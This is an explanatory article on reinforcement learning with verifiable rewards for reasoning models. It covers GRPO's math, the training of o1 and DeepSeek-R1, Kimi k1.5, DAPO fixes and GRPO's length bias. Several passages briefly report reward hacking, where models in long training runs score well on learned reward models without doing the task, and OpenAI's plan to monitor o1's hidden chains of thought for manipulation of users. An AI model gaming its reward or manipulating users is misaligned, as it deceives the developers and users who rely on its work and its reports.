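# Reinforcement learning for reasoning models in 2024 and 2025, and later efforts to explain its effects

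## What is a reasoning model, and how does reinforcement learning train one?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out many intermediate steps before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, made these models widely known, and other developers soon followed. The main method used to train them is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks the answers, and the training makes the responses that ended in correct answers more likely. Test scores rose a great deal, but since 2025 researchers have disagreed about whether the training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Much of that dispute depends on details of the training procedure and on how researchers measure success.

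### From predicting text to solving problems

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

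Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $|y|$ its length in tokens, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions, which here are tokens.

Training begins with pretraining, which adjusts a model's parameters so that it better predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. For example, Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a base model may follow the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy. In comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning, "base model" more loosely means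 the model from which the run started, which in some experiments has already had training beyond pretraining.

The simplest form of further training is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to assign high probability to those responses, token by token. If a stronger model wrote the responses, the procedure is called distillation. Either way, the model learns to imitate text that a person or another model wrote.

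A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. It helps partly because each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the model can use an intermediate result it has written down in the next step. Ordinary language models write short chains of thought when a prompt asks them to go step by step, while reasoning models write them without being asked and can continue for thousands of tokens on hard problems.

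### One training step

RLVR needs problems with answers that a program can check. This program, called a verifier, is often trivial. In one of Lambert's examples, the model must find the sum of all primes below 20. The model puts its final answer in a marked box, and the verifier extracts it with a simple search pattern and compares it with 77. The model gets a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the verifier runs the model's code against a set of tests and commonly gives a reward of 1 only if the code passes every test.

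In each training step, the current model writes several complete responses to the same problem. These responses, called rollouts, differ because the program draws tokens at random. The verifier scores each final answer. The training algorithm then compares the scores and raises or lowers the probability of every token in each rollout. Training then continues with the updated model on the next batch of problems.

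The aim of all this is to maximise the expected reward, which Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write as

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[\,r\,]\Big],\qquad r=\mathcal{V}(x,y)\in\{0,1\}$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of training problems, $\mathcal{V}$ is the verifier, $r$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. $J$ is the chance that the model correctly answers a randomly chosen problem in one attempt.

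To increase $J$, the algorithm needs its gradient, the direction in which to nudge the parameters. The verifier offers no gradient of its own, since it is ordinary code that returns a 0 or a 1. A standard result, the policy gradient, gets around this. The parameters affect $J$ only through the probabilities of the responses, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. It follows that

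$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[A\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $A$ can be the reward itself, or the reward minus some baseline that does not depend on the response. Each term in the sum is the direction that makes one token more likely in its place. So the algorithm can sample responses and push all the tokens of each one up or down in proportion to $A$. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes it less noisy. It also changes what happens to failures. With raw 0/1 rewards a wrong rollout has no effect at all, whereas with a baseline it produces a push downward.

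A rollout's advantage is how much better or worse it scored than the average it is compared with. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that DeepSeek later used for R1, takes that average from the rollouts for the same problem. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

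Suppose the model writes 16 rollouts for a problem, the number used in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and 4 of them are correct. The mean reward is $4/16=0.25$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$. The normalized reward is $(1-0.25)/0.433=+1.73$ for a correct rollout and $(0-0.25)/0.433=-0.58$ for a wrong one. Every token in a correct rollout gets the same +1.73, whether it is part of the decisive step or just a comma. The update resembles supervised fine-tuning on the model's four correct rollouts, together with a weaker push away from each of the twelve wrong ones.

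The numbers shift with the success rate:

| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large push upward, and a rare failure gets a large push downward. In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero for every rollout. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The group therefore contributes no learning signal, even if its 16 attempts are long and varied. For this reason, many developers filter their training problems in advance. Lambert says the usual filter keeps problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time.

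### The full GRPO objective

The complete objective adds two brakes to this scheme. In the form that *DeepSeekMath* gives, with the symbols used above, it is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Bigg[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{G\,|y_i|}\Bigg]$$

$$\ell_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}$$

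Here $\ell_{i,t}$ is the contribution of token $t$ in rollout $i$. The sums average these contributions over the tokens within each rollout and over the $G$ rollouts. The division by the length $|y_i|$ is one of the parts of the algorithm that researchers later tried to fix. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares a token's probability under the current model with its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version that generated the rollouts. The two differ because generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so developers often make several updates from one batch. For R1, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 portions, with one update for each. Every ratio is 1 at the first update and can move away from 1 as later updates change the model.

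The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$ and any ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ with $1+\varepsilon$. For example, let $\varepsilon=0.2$ and let a token have probability 0.10 when the model wrote it. If the rollout was correct, the objective increases as the token's probability rises to 0.12 and is flat beyond that. If the rollout was wrong, the objective increases as the probability falls to 0.08 and is flat below that. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, it limits changes in only one direction for each token. If updates from other rollouts have lowered the probability of a token from the correct rollout to 0.05, its ratio is 0.5 and the unclipped term is smaller, so the full gradient toward a higher probability remains.

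The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping limits the incentive to change a token's probability but sets no hard limit on the probability ratio itself. All tokens share the same parameters, so an update meant for one token can carry another past the boundary. Developers also disagree widely about how large to make the clipping range, which is set by $\varepsilon$. DeepSeek used $\varepsilon=10$ for the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, which put the lower boundary at $1-10=-9$. A ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so the clip never applied to tokens in wrong rollouts.

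The second brake is the penalty $\beta D_{i,t}$ for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy that is usually the model from the start of the run. $D_{i,t}$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}-1$$

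The penalty is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives a token probability 0.10 and the trained model gives it 0.20, the penalty before weighting is $0.5-\log 0.5-1\approx0.19$. The weight $\beta$ was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1. For R1, DeepSeek also replaced the frozen reference model with the latest model every 400 steps. Many later projects dropped the penalty.

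### What GRPO removed from PPO

The ratio, the clip and the minimum come from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced. PPO, however, gets its baseline from a value network, a second network trained alongside the model to read a partial response and predict the reward that the finished response will earn. The advantage can then vary from token to token. If the predicted reward jumps after a line of working, the tokens in that line get a higher advantage. GRPO instead gives every token in a rollout the same advantage.

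The value network is typically about as large as the model itself, so it adds a lot of memory use and computation. Its predictions are difficult because the reward arrives only at the end, and *DeepSeek-R1* argues that long chains of thought make them harder still, since a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. PPO as usually applied to language models also subtracts the drift penalty from the reward at every token, so a longer response accumulates more of it, which may discourage length. GRPO instead keeps the penalty outside the reward.

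DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on a set of competition mathematics problems, using a DeepSeek coding model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common default for one setting, $\lambda$, but came close once the researchers tuned it, so the comparison does not show that GRPO learns better. The tuned value relies least on the value network's predictions partway through a response, which fits the argument that those predictions are hard to learn. The practical case for GRPO is that it needs less compute and less tuning.

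### What the reward leaves out

The training procedure does not specify what good reasoning is. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first model in the R1 project, with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for format, given for placing the reasoning between the required tags. Neither depends on the content of the reasoning. A rollout in which two arithmetic errors happen to cancel gets the full positive advantage on every step, including the errors, while a rollout with eleven sound steps and a mistake in the twelfth gets a negative advantage on all twelve.

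Reinforcement learning can lead a model to check its work, try a second approach or write at greater length without anyone telling it to. If checking occurs more often in correct rollouts than in wrong ones, then over many thousands of rollouts, training raises the probability of the tokens that express checking more often than it lowers it, and checking becomes more common. A useless habit that happens to accompany correct answers can become more common in the same way.

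*DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a second model scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. DeepSeek decided against using any learned scoring model for the reasoning problems in R1 because it had observed that models in long training runs find ways to score well without doing the task. Rewarding only final answers restricts training to problems whose answers can be checked. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the R1 training data because their correctness was too hard to determine.

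### Measuring success: pass@1 and pass@k

A model's answers vary from one sample to the next, so a single attempt at each problem is a poor measure of its ability. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over problems. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), by Chen, Tworek and colleagues, OpenAI's programming model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one sample each (pass@1) and 70.2% with 100 (pass@100).

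The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw $k$ answers per problem and see whether any is right, but the result is noisy. Another shortcut is to estimate the single-sample success rate $\hat p$ and compute $1-(1-\hat p)^k$. That gives too low a figure on average, because the curve flattens as $\hat p$ rises: an overestimate of $\hat p$ adds less to the result than an equal underestimate takes away. Chen and colleagues instead draw $n\geq k$ answers, count the number $c$ that are correct, and use

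$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers, out of the $n$ drawn, that contain no correct answer. This estimator is unbiased, and one batch of $n$ answers is enough to estimate pass@$k$ for every $k$ up to $n$. With 16 answers of which 4 are correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is $1-495/1820=0.73$. The two formulas are easy to confuse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the unbiased formula but then, for 50 correct answers out of 200, gives a pass@10 of about 0.94, which is the value from the shortcut. The unbiased formula gives 0.95.

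Pass@k at large $k$ measures coverage, the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts. The result depends on the sampling temperature. A higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random, so the answers vary more, which helps when only one of them has to be right. For one small version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Lucky guesses can also raise the score. Yue and colleagues note that in mathematics a faulty chain of thought can still end in the right number, and that this matters more as $k$ grows, whereas code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

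Pass@k also applies to training, since a problem's pass@16 is the chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one correct answer. On one of the programming problems that Chen and colleagues print, Codex had a single-sample success rate of 0.005. At that rate, about 92% of groups of 16 would contain no correct rollout and so provide no learning signal. With 64 rollouts per problem, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, about 73% of groups would still have no correct rollout.

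## How were the first reasoning models made?

The researchers who built the first reasoning models expected a language model to do better if it could work on a problem for longer, but they didn't know how to get one to do so. OpenAI managed it first, with o1, but published little about its method. Four months later DeepSeek published most of the method behind R1, including some of the attempts that failed. This makes it much easier to tell what the builders of R1 predicted and what they found by experiment than it is for o1.

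### OpenAI's o1

The main public source on o1 is OpenAI's announcement of September 12, 2024, *Learning to reason with LLMs*. OpenAI tested the model on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question exam for strong US high school students. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can check it. With one sample per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems. GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model at the time, solved 12% according to the main text and 9.3% according to the appendix. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, and to 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers.

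OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. It also published two plots showing that AIME accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of compute used for reinforcement learning and with the amount used for answering. The company said that o1 had learned through this training to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when stuck. OpenAI did not name the algorithm, describe the training problems or explain where the reward came from. It also did not say whether it had first fine-tuned the model on examples of long reasoning, which matters for working out where the new behaviours came from.

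The company also hid o1's chains of thought and showed users a model-written summary instead. It said that it wanted to monitor the raw text, for example for signs that a model was manipulating the user, and thought this would work only if it did not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies. It did not want to show users text that had not been trained to comply. It also cited competitive advantage. In a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, o1 researcher Noam Brown compared the decision to keeping a model's weights private.

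Outsiders had to infer how o1 worked from the announcement. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, concluded that o1 runs no separate search program. On this reading, reinforcement learning had made the model better at searching within its own chain of thought, where it could try an approach, drop it and try another. The essay acknowledged that nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how o1 worked.

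OpenAI's reasoning project was called Q\*, then Strawberry, then o1, according to Core Memory, a podcast that interviewed Jerry Tworek, who worked on it under all three names. In an October 2024 talk, also titled *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's Giambattista Parascandolo went back to his slides from 2021. That year he had given GPT-3 a problem about a shop that sells 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, at 7 kilograms each. GPT-3 answered 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When he asked it to think first, it worked out 203 kilograms and 119 kilograms and added them to get 322. Such prompts helped, but the reasoning was unreliable and short. Models also had little text from which to learn better reasoning, since people rarely write down their inner monologue. Many researchers therefore hoped that reinforcement learning would let a model develop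 its own way of reasoning.

That hope, which specified a tool and a goal but almost nothing else, is the nearest thing to an advance hypothesis in the public record of o1. Brown had worked on poker programs and knew that game-playing programs often play far better when they have time to search. He told Sequoia Capital that the direction looked promising but the path was never clear, and that much of the earlier research "didn't actually pan out". The team wanted its models to backtrack and often discussed how to make them do it. Eventually it tried letting the model think for longer, "at least as a baseline", and found that the model began to backtrack and correct itself.

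Hunter Lightman, another member of the team, had spent most of two and a half years trying to improve OpenAI's models at mathematics, partly by building specialised systems. After "a bunch of fixes and changes", a model trained with the new method outscored all of them. When he read its chains of thought, he saw it stop, label a step as wrong and go back. He had doubted that a program that predicts one token after another would ever do this.

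These recollections come from people whose project had just succeeded, and they leave out the fixes. When OpenAI's researchers call backtracking emergent, they seem to mean that they did not have to build it in, although they wanted it and were looking for it. OpenAI has not published the training data, so no outsider can check whether earlier training had already included examples of backtracking.

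### Verifiable rewards before R1

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in November 2024. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open recipe for turning a base model into an assistant. Developers of assistants already used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, the reward model, learns from people's preferences and scores each response. The Tulu 3 team kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verifier.

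The team credited earlier researchers with doing the same for mathematics alone. It extended the idea to other tasks that a program can check, such as following precise instructions about a response's form, and made it one stage of a general training recipe. It ran RLVR late in training, with PPO, on a model that had already learned from preference data. Scores improved on targeted tests such as GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and held steady on other tests.

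The verifier and the idea of rewarding only correct answers both predate R1. DeepSeek applied them to much harder problems, trained for far longer, and started from a model that had seen no fine-tuning examples.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and started reinforcement learning directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the team hypothesized that human-written reasoning might limit what a model explores. People who write out solutions tend to leave out their checking and second thoughts, and a model that imitates them can't easily find ways of reasoning that they never used.

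DeepSeek found out by trial how large the base model had to be. It first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their responses grew longer but became repetitive, and their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. Promising results from a trial at about 30 billion parameters gave the team the confidence to run the full-size training.

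DeepSeek concludes that the success of reinforcement learning from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity, but the base model's training data may matter too. The team also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for about 10,000 updates. Qwen2-Math-7B is the same size as the 7-billion-parameter model that failed, yet it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

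For the full run, DeepSeek gave the model a short prompt that specified which tags to use but offered no advice on how to reason. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. The rewards depended only on the final answer and the format. The problems came from mathematics, programming, science and logic. The science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, so a blind guess would have earned the accuracy reward 12.5% to 25% of the time.

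The model's average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, though the version of the paper that DeepSeek released in January 2025 put the final figure at 71.0%. With a majority vote over several answers, accuracy reached 86.7%. Responses grew longer on average throughout training, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, including in one passage that the team called an "aha moment".

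Training led the model to write longer responses, but only within a token limit that DeepSeek's engineers set. At step 8,200 they doubled the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and DeepSeek reports that accuracy and length both jumped as a result. DeepSeek's claim that the increase in length was "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications" is therefore too strong.

Some of the AIME score could have come from memory, since V3-Base's training data runs to July 2024, several months after that year's exams. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a sequence of ten words with a test problem, but it acknowledges that paraphrased problems may have remained. The 2025 exam is a better check because R1, the finished model, could not have seen its problems in training. R1 solved 75% of them, so memorised answers cannot account for most of the gain.

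In DeepSeek's paper, the account of why the training worked fits poorly with the opening hypothesis that skipping fine-tuning would let new ways of reasoning develop. Pretraining had exposed V3-Base to a great deal of mathematics and code, along with some web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek suggests that the base model could therefore already generate plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen the good ones. Later researchers would argue over these two descriptions.

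### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at competition problems, but its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It was also weak at writing and following instructions. DeepSeek fixed these problems in four stages, each of which produced a new model.

First, the team collected thousands of problems, sampled R1-Zero's responses and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style, then a language model rewrote more in the same style and people checked the results. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on these examples, which gave R1-Dev1. The team preferred first-person reasoning that began by making sense of the problem and included reflection and verification. It says it did this mainly to please users, and it warns that R1's vivid style mostly reflects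 this engineering and is no sign of human-like intelligence. R1-Zero is therefore better evidence than R1 of how reinforcement learning alone shapes a model's reasoning.

In the second stage, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on Dev1, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, to produce Dev2. In the third, it used Dev2 to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples and added about 200,000 others on subjects such as writing and factual questions. It then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on these examples to produce Dev3. The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, which turned Dev3 into R1. Verifiers scored answers to the reasoning problems, while learned reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 steps because longer training on them risked reward hacking, in which a model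 raises its score without doing the task better.

The scores below are percentages, except for the Codeforces ratings. CNMO is a Chinese high school mathematics olympiad, and Codeforces is a competitive programming site. IF-Eval tests how well a model follows explicit instructions, and ArenaHard uses another model to judge answers to open-ended requests.

| Model | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval | ArenaHard |
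|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 77.9 | 88.1 | 1444 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | V3-Base fine-tuned on thousands of rewritten responses | 59.0 | 58.0 | 1534 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on Dev1 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 1687 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | V3-Base fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 1746 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on Dev3 with mixed rewards | 79.8 | 78.8 | 2029 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

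The first repair made the model much better at following instructions and cost it 19 points on AIME, which DeepSeek puts down to the small number of examples. But Dev1 did not start from R1-Zero. It started from the same base model, whose AIME accuracy was 15.6% at the beginning of the R1-Zero run. Measured from there, a few thousand examples bought about 43 points, roughly 70% of what R1-Zero gained in 10,400 steps. (The examples existed only because R1-Zero did.)

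In Dev2, reinforcement learning recovered 15 of the lost points but barely improved instruction following. Dev3 scored slightly higher on AIME than R1-Zero and 4 points higher than Dev2, even though DeepSeek had run no reinforcement learning on its parameters. Training a fresh copy of the base model to imitate a large collection of correct responses was enough to transfer the skill.

The final stage added 1.7 points on AIME and nearly 17 on ArenaHard. DeepSeek describes the late gains in mathematics and code as marginal, although the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points. The whole pipeline looks less successful on some benchmarks other than AIME, where R1 did not recover all the performance lost to the repairs. R1 finished more than 9 points below R1-Zero on CNMO, and it scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 75.8% for R1-Zero.

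The comparison between R1-Zero and Dev2 is a poor test of the hypothesis about human-written reasoning. Dev2 had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and it ended up worse at competition mathematics but much better at programming. However, the two runs also differed in other ways, including the token budget late in training and the language reward, and most of the content of Dev1's examples came from R1-Zero. A proper test would run the same reinforcement learning twice from V3-Base, with fine-tuning on human-written solutions before only one of the runs.

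DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from the third stage to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, without any reinforcement learning. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of AIME 2024, three times GPT-4o's score. To compare this method, called distillation, with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The distilled copy scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, and the copy trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. Distillation was therefore the better choice for a developer with a small model and access to a strong one. But somebody else has to train the strong model first, and DeepSeek expects that going beyond existing abilities will still take larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

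### What the training cost

DeepSeek estimates that training R1 cost $294,000, based on 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Of that, $202,000 went to training R1-Zero, $10,000 to creating the fine-tuning data, and $82,000 to training R1 itself. The R1-Zero run took about 198 hours on 512 chips.

The $294,000 covers only those three items. It excludes the pretraining of V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens and the trial at 30 billion parameters, which ran on a different type of chip. It also excludes failed runs on smaller models, methods that DeepSeek abandoned, salaries and the work of human annotators. The figure is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the successful runs for someone who already had the base model, the training method and the training problems. Developing the method cost more, but DeepSeek has not said how much.

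### The methods that DeepSeek abandoned

Two of the failed attempts used ideas that many researchers in 2024 thought promising. The first was the process reward model, the step-by-step scorer that DeepSeek had already tried in *DeepSeekMath*. Lightman had led one of the best-known studies of the idea before o1. DeepSeek gives three reasons for giving it up:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
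- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling does not scale.
- A learned scorer invites reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up takes extra compute and complicates the pipeline.

DeepSeek still found such models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search. OpenAI similarly used a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers from o1.

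The other method DeepSeek tried was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used to look ahead. The search explores a tree of possible continuations and spends more effort on the branches that a value network rates highly. The team prompted its model to mark off separate reasoning steps, searched over them for correct answers, and trained both the model and the value network on the results, aiming to repeat the cycle. The number of possible continuations of a text grows exponentially and is vastly larger than the number of legal moves in Go. DeepSeek therefore capped how far the search could extend each branch point, which could leave the model stuck on mediocre solutions. The value network was also hard to train well, and because it guided every step, its errors went straight into the training data.

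DeepSeek provides no scores for either attempt and says its failures do not mean the methods can't work. Both methods were more elaborate than the simple recipe, and the team dropped them when they gave too little improvement for the effort.

### Kimi k1.5

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, used a similar method. It released its model Kimi k1.5 on January 20, 2025, the same day as R1, as the blogger morluto points out. According to *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the team trained the model by reinforcement learning on the correctness of its answers, without tree search, process reward models or a value network. The model scored 77.5% on AIME 2024.

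Moonshot made a different argument against the value network. An accurate value network would immediately give a low value to a wrong step partway through a problem, and training would make such steps rarer. But a model that takes a wrong step, notices the error and recovers has practised something useful. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the wrong step and the recovery both earn full reward when that answer is correct. DeepSeek had objected mainly to the computing resources the value network needed and the difficulty of training it, whereas Moonshot's argument would apply even to a perfect one.

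The two companies made similar choices, which is some evidence that the simple method is robust. But both released their models after OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning on the chain of thought worked and kept improving with more compute, and knowing this must have made it much easier to persist with a simple method.

Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot fine-tuned Kimi k1.5 on a small set of examples that demonstrated planning and reflection, whereas DeepSeek left R1-Zero to develop such behaviour during reinforcement learning. Moonshot also added a length penalty, while DeepSeek let R1-Zero's responses grow up to the token budget. The two models nevertheless scored within half a point of each other on AIME. Their base models and training data also differed, so this does not refute DeepSeek's hypothesis about human-written reasoning, but it does show that a developer did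 not have to skip supervised fine-tuning to reach that score.

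## How were the training recipes improved after DeepSeek-R1?

Developers who tried to repeat DeepSeek's results with plain GRPO often fell well short. Researchers at ByteDance used it to train Qwen2.5-32B and scored 30% on AIME 2024, whereas DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model. They suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details. During 2025, they and others published many fixes. Typically, a team noticed a problem in training, changed one part of the algorithm, saw scores rise and offered an explanation. Later comparisons found that many of the gains depended on the model, the data and the rest of the recipe.

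### DAPO: from 30% to 50%

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, describe how ByteDance and Tsinghua University closed the gap, using half as many training steps as DeepSeek. They added five changes one after another:

| Recipe | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore rollouts that hit the token budget | 36 |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + penalise very long rollouts gradually | 41 |
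| + weight tokens equally within a group | 42 |
| + replace groups whose rewards are all the same | 50 |

The first and third changes deal with rollouts that the program cuts off at the token budget. The team had been penalizing these, so a sound chain of thought could lose reward just for being too long. The first change left them out of the update, which added 6 points. The third replaced the sudden penalty with a gradual one, which is zero up to 16,384 tokens and falls linearly to −1 at the limit of 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore gets a reward of 0.5 instead of 1.

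The higher clipping limit was a response to falling entropy. Early in training, the model nearly always chose the same next token, and some groups contained almost identical rollouts. The team attributed this to the upper limit. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, whereas a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability. Consistent with this explanation, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. The team raised the upper $\varepsilon$ to 0.28 but kept the lower one unchanged, because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero.

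The limit applies afresh to each batch, so the small difference between 0.012 and 0.0128 compounds. A token that reached its limit ten times in a row would go from a probability of 0.01 to 0.06 under the old setting and to 0.12 under the new one. DeepSeek's $\varepsilon=10$ for R1 was far looser than either. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and a high one can make training unstable.

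Dynamic sampling produced the largest gain. The model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all receive the same reward, and all-correct groups became more common as it improved. The DAPO team therefore kept generating rollouts until it had a full batch of groups with mixed results. This takes more rollouts per step, a drawback that *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also notes. Total training time hardly changed on the team's system, because a few very long rollouts already took up most of the generation time and the model needed fewer steps.

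The table shows the changes added in only one order. Dynamic sampling added 8 points to a recipe that already had the other four changes, and it might have added more or less to plain GRPO. Yu and colleagues also admit that changes they had good reason to think would help often did not work as expected in practice.

### The length bias

Weighting tokens equally added only one point, but it addressed a flaw in GRPO that turned out to matter for interpreting the results. GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length. The DAPO team argued that this gives tokens in long rollouts too little weight, so the model learns less from good long reasoning and is punished too little for long stretches of gibberish. Four days later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out which answers the division favours in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

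At the first update after sampling, when every probability ratio is 1, the weight on each token of rollout $i$ is

$$\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}$$

apart from a constant that all the rollouts share. For the earlier example of 4 correct rollouts out of 16, with advantages of −0.58 and +1.73, the weights are:

| Length of rollout | Weight per token if wrong | Weight per token if correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | −0.00058 | +0.00173 |
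| 4,000 tokens | −0.00014 | +0.00043 |

The policy gradient formula has no such division, so every token of a wrong rollout would get the same −0.58. With the division, each token of the long wrong answer is penalised only a quarter as much as each token of the short one. This bias favours longer answers when the model is wrong and shorter ones when it is right, so the specific prediction is that wrong answers will grow longer.

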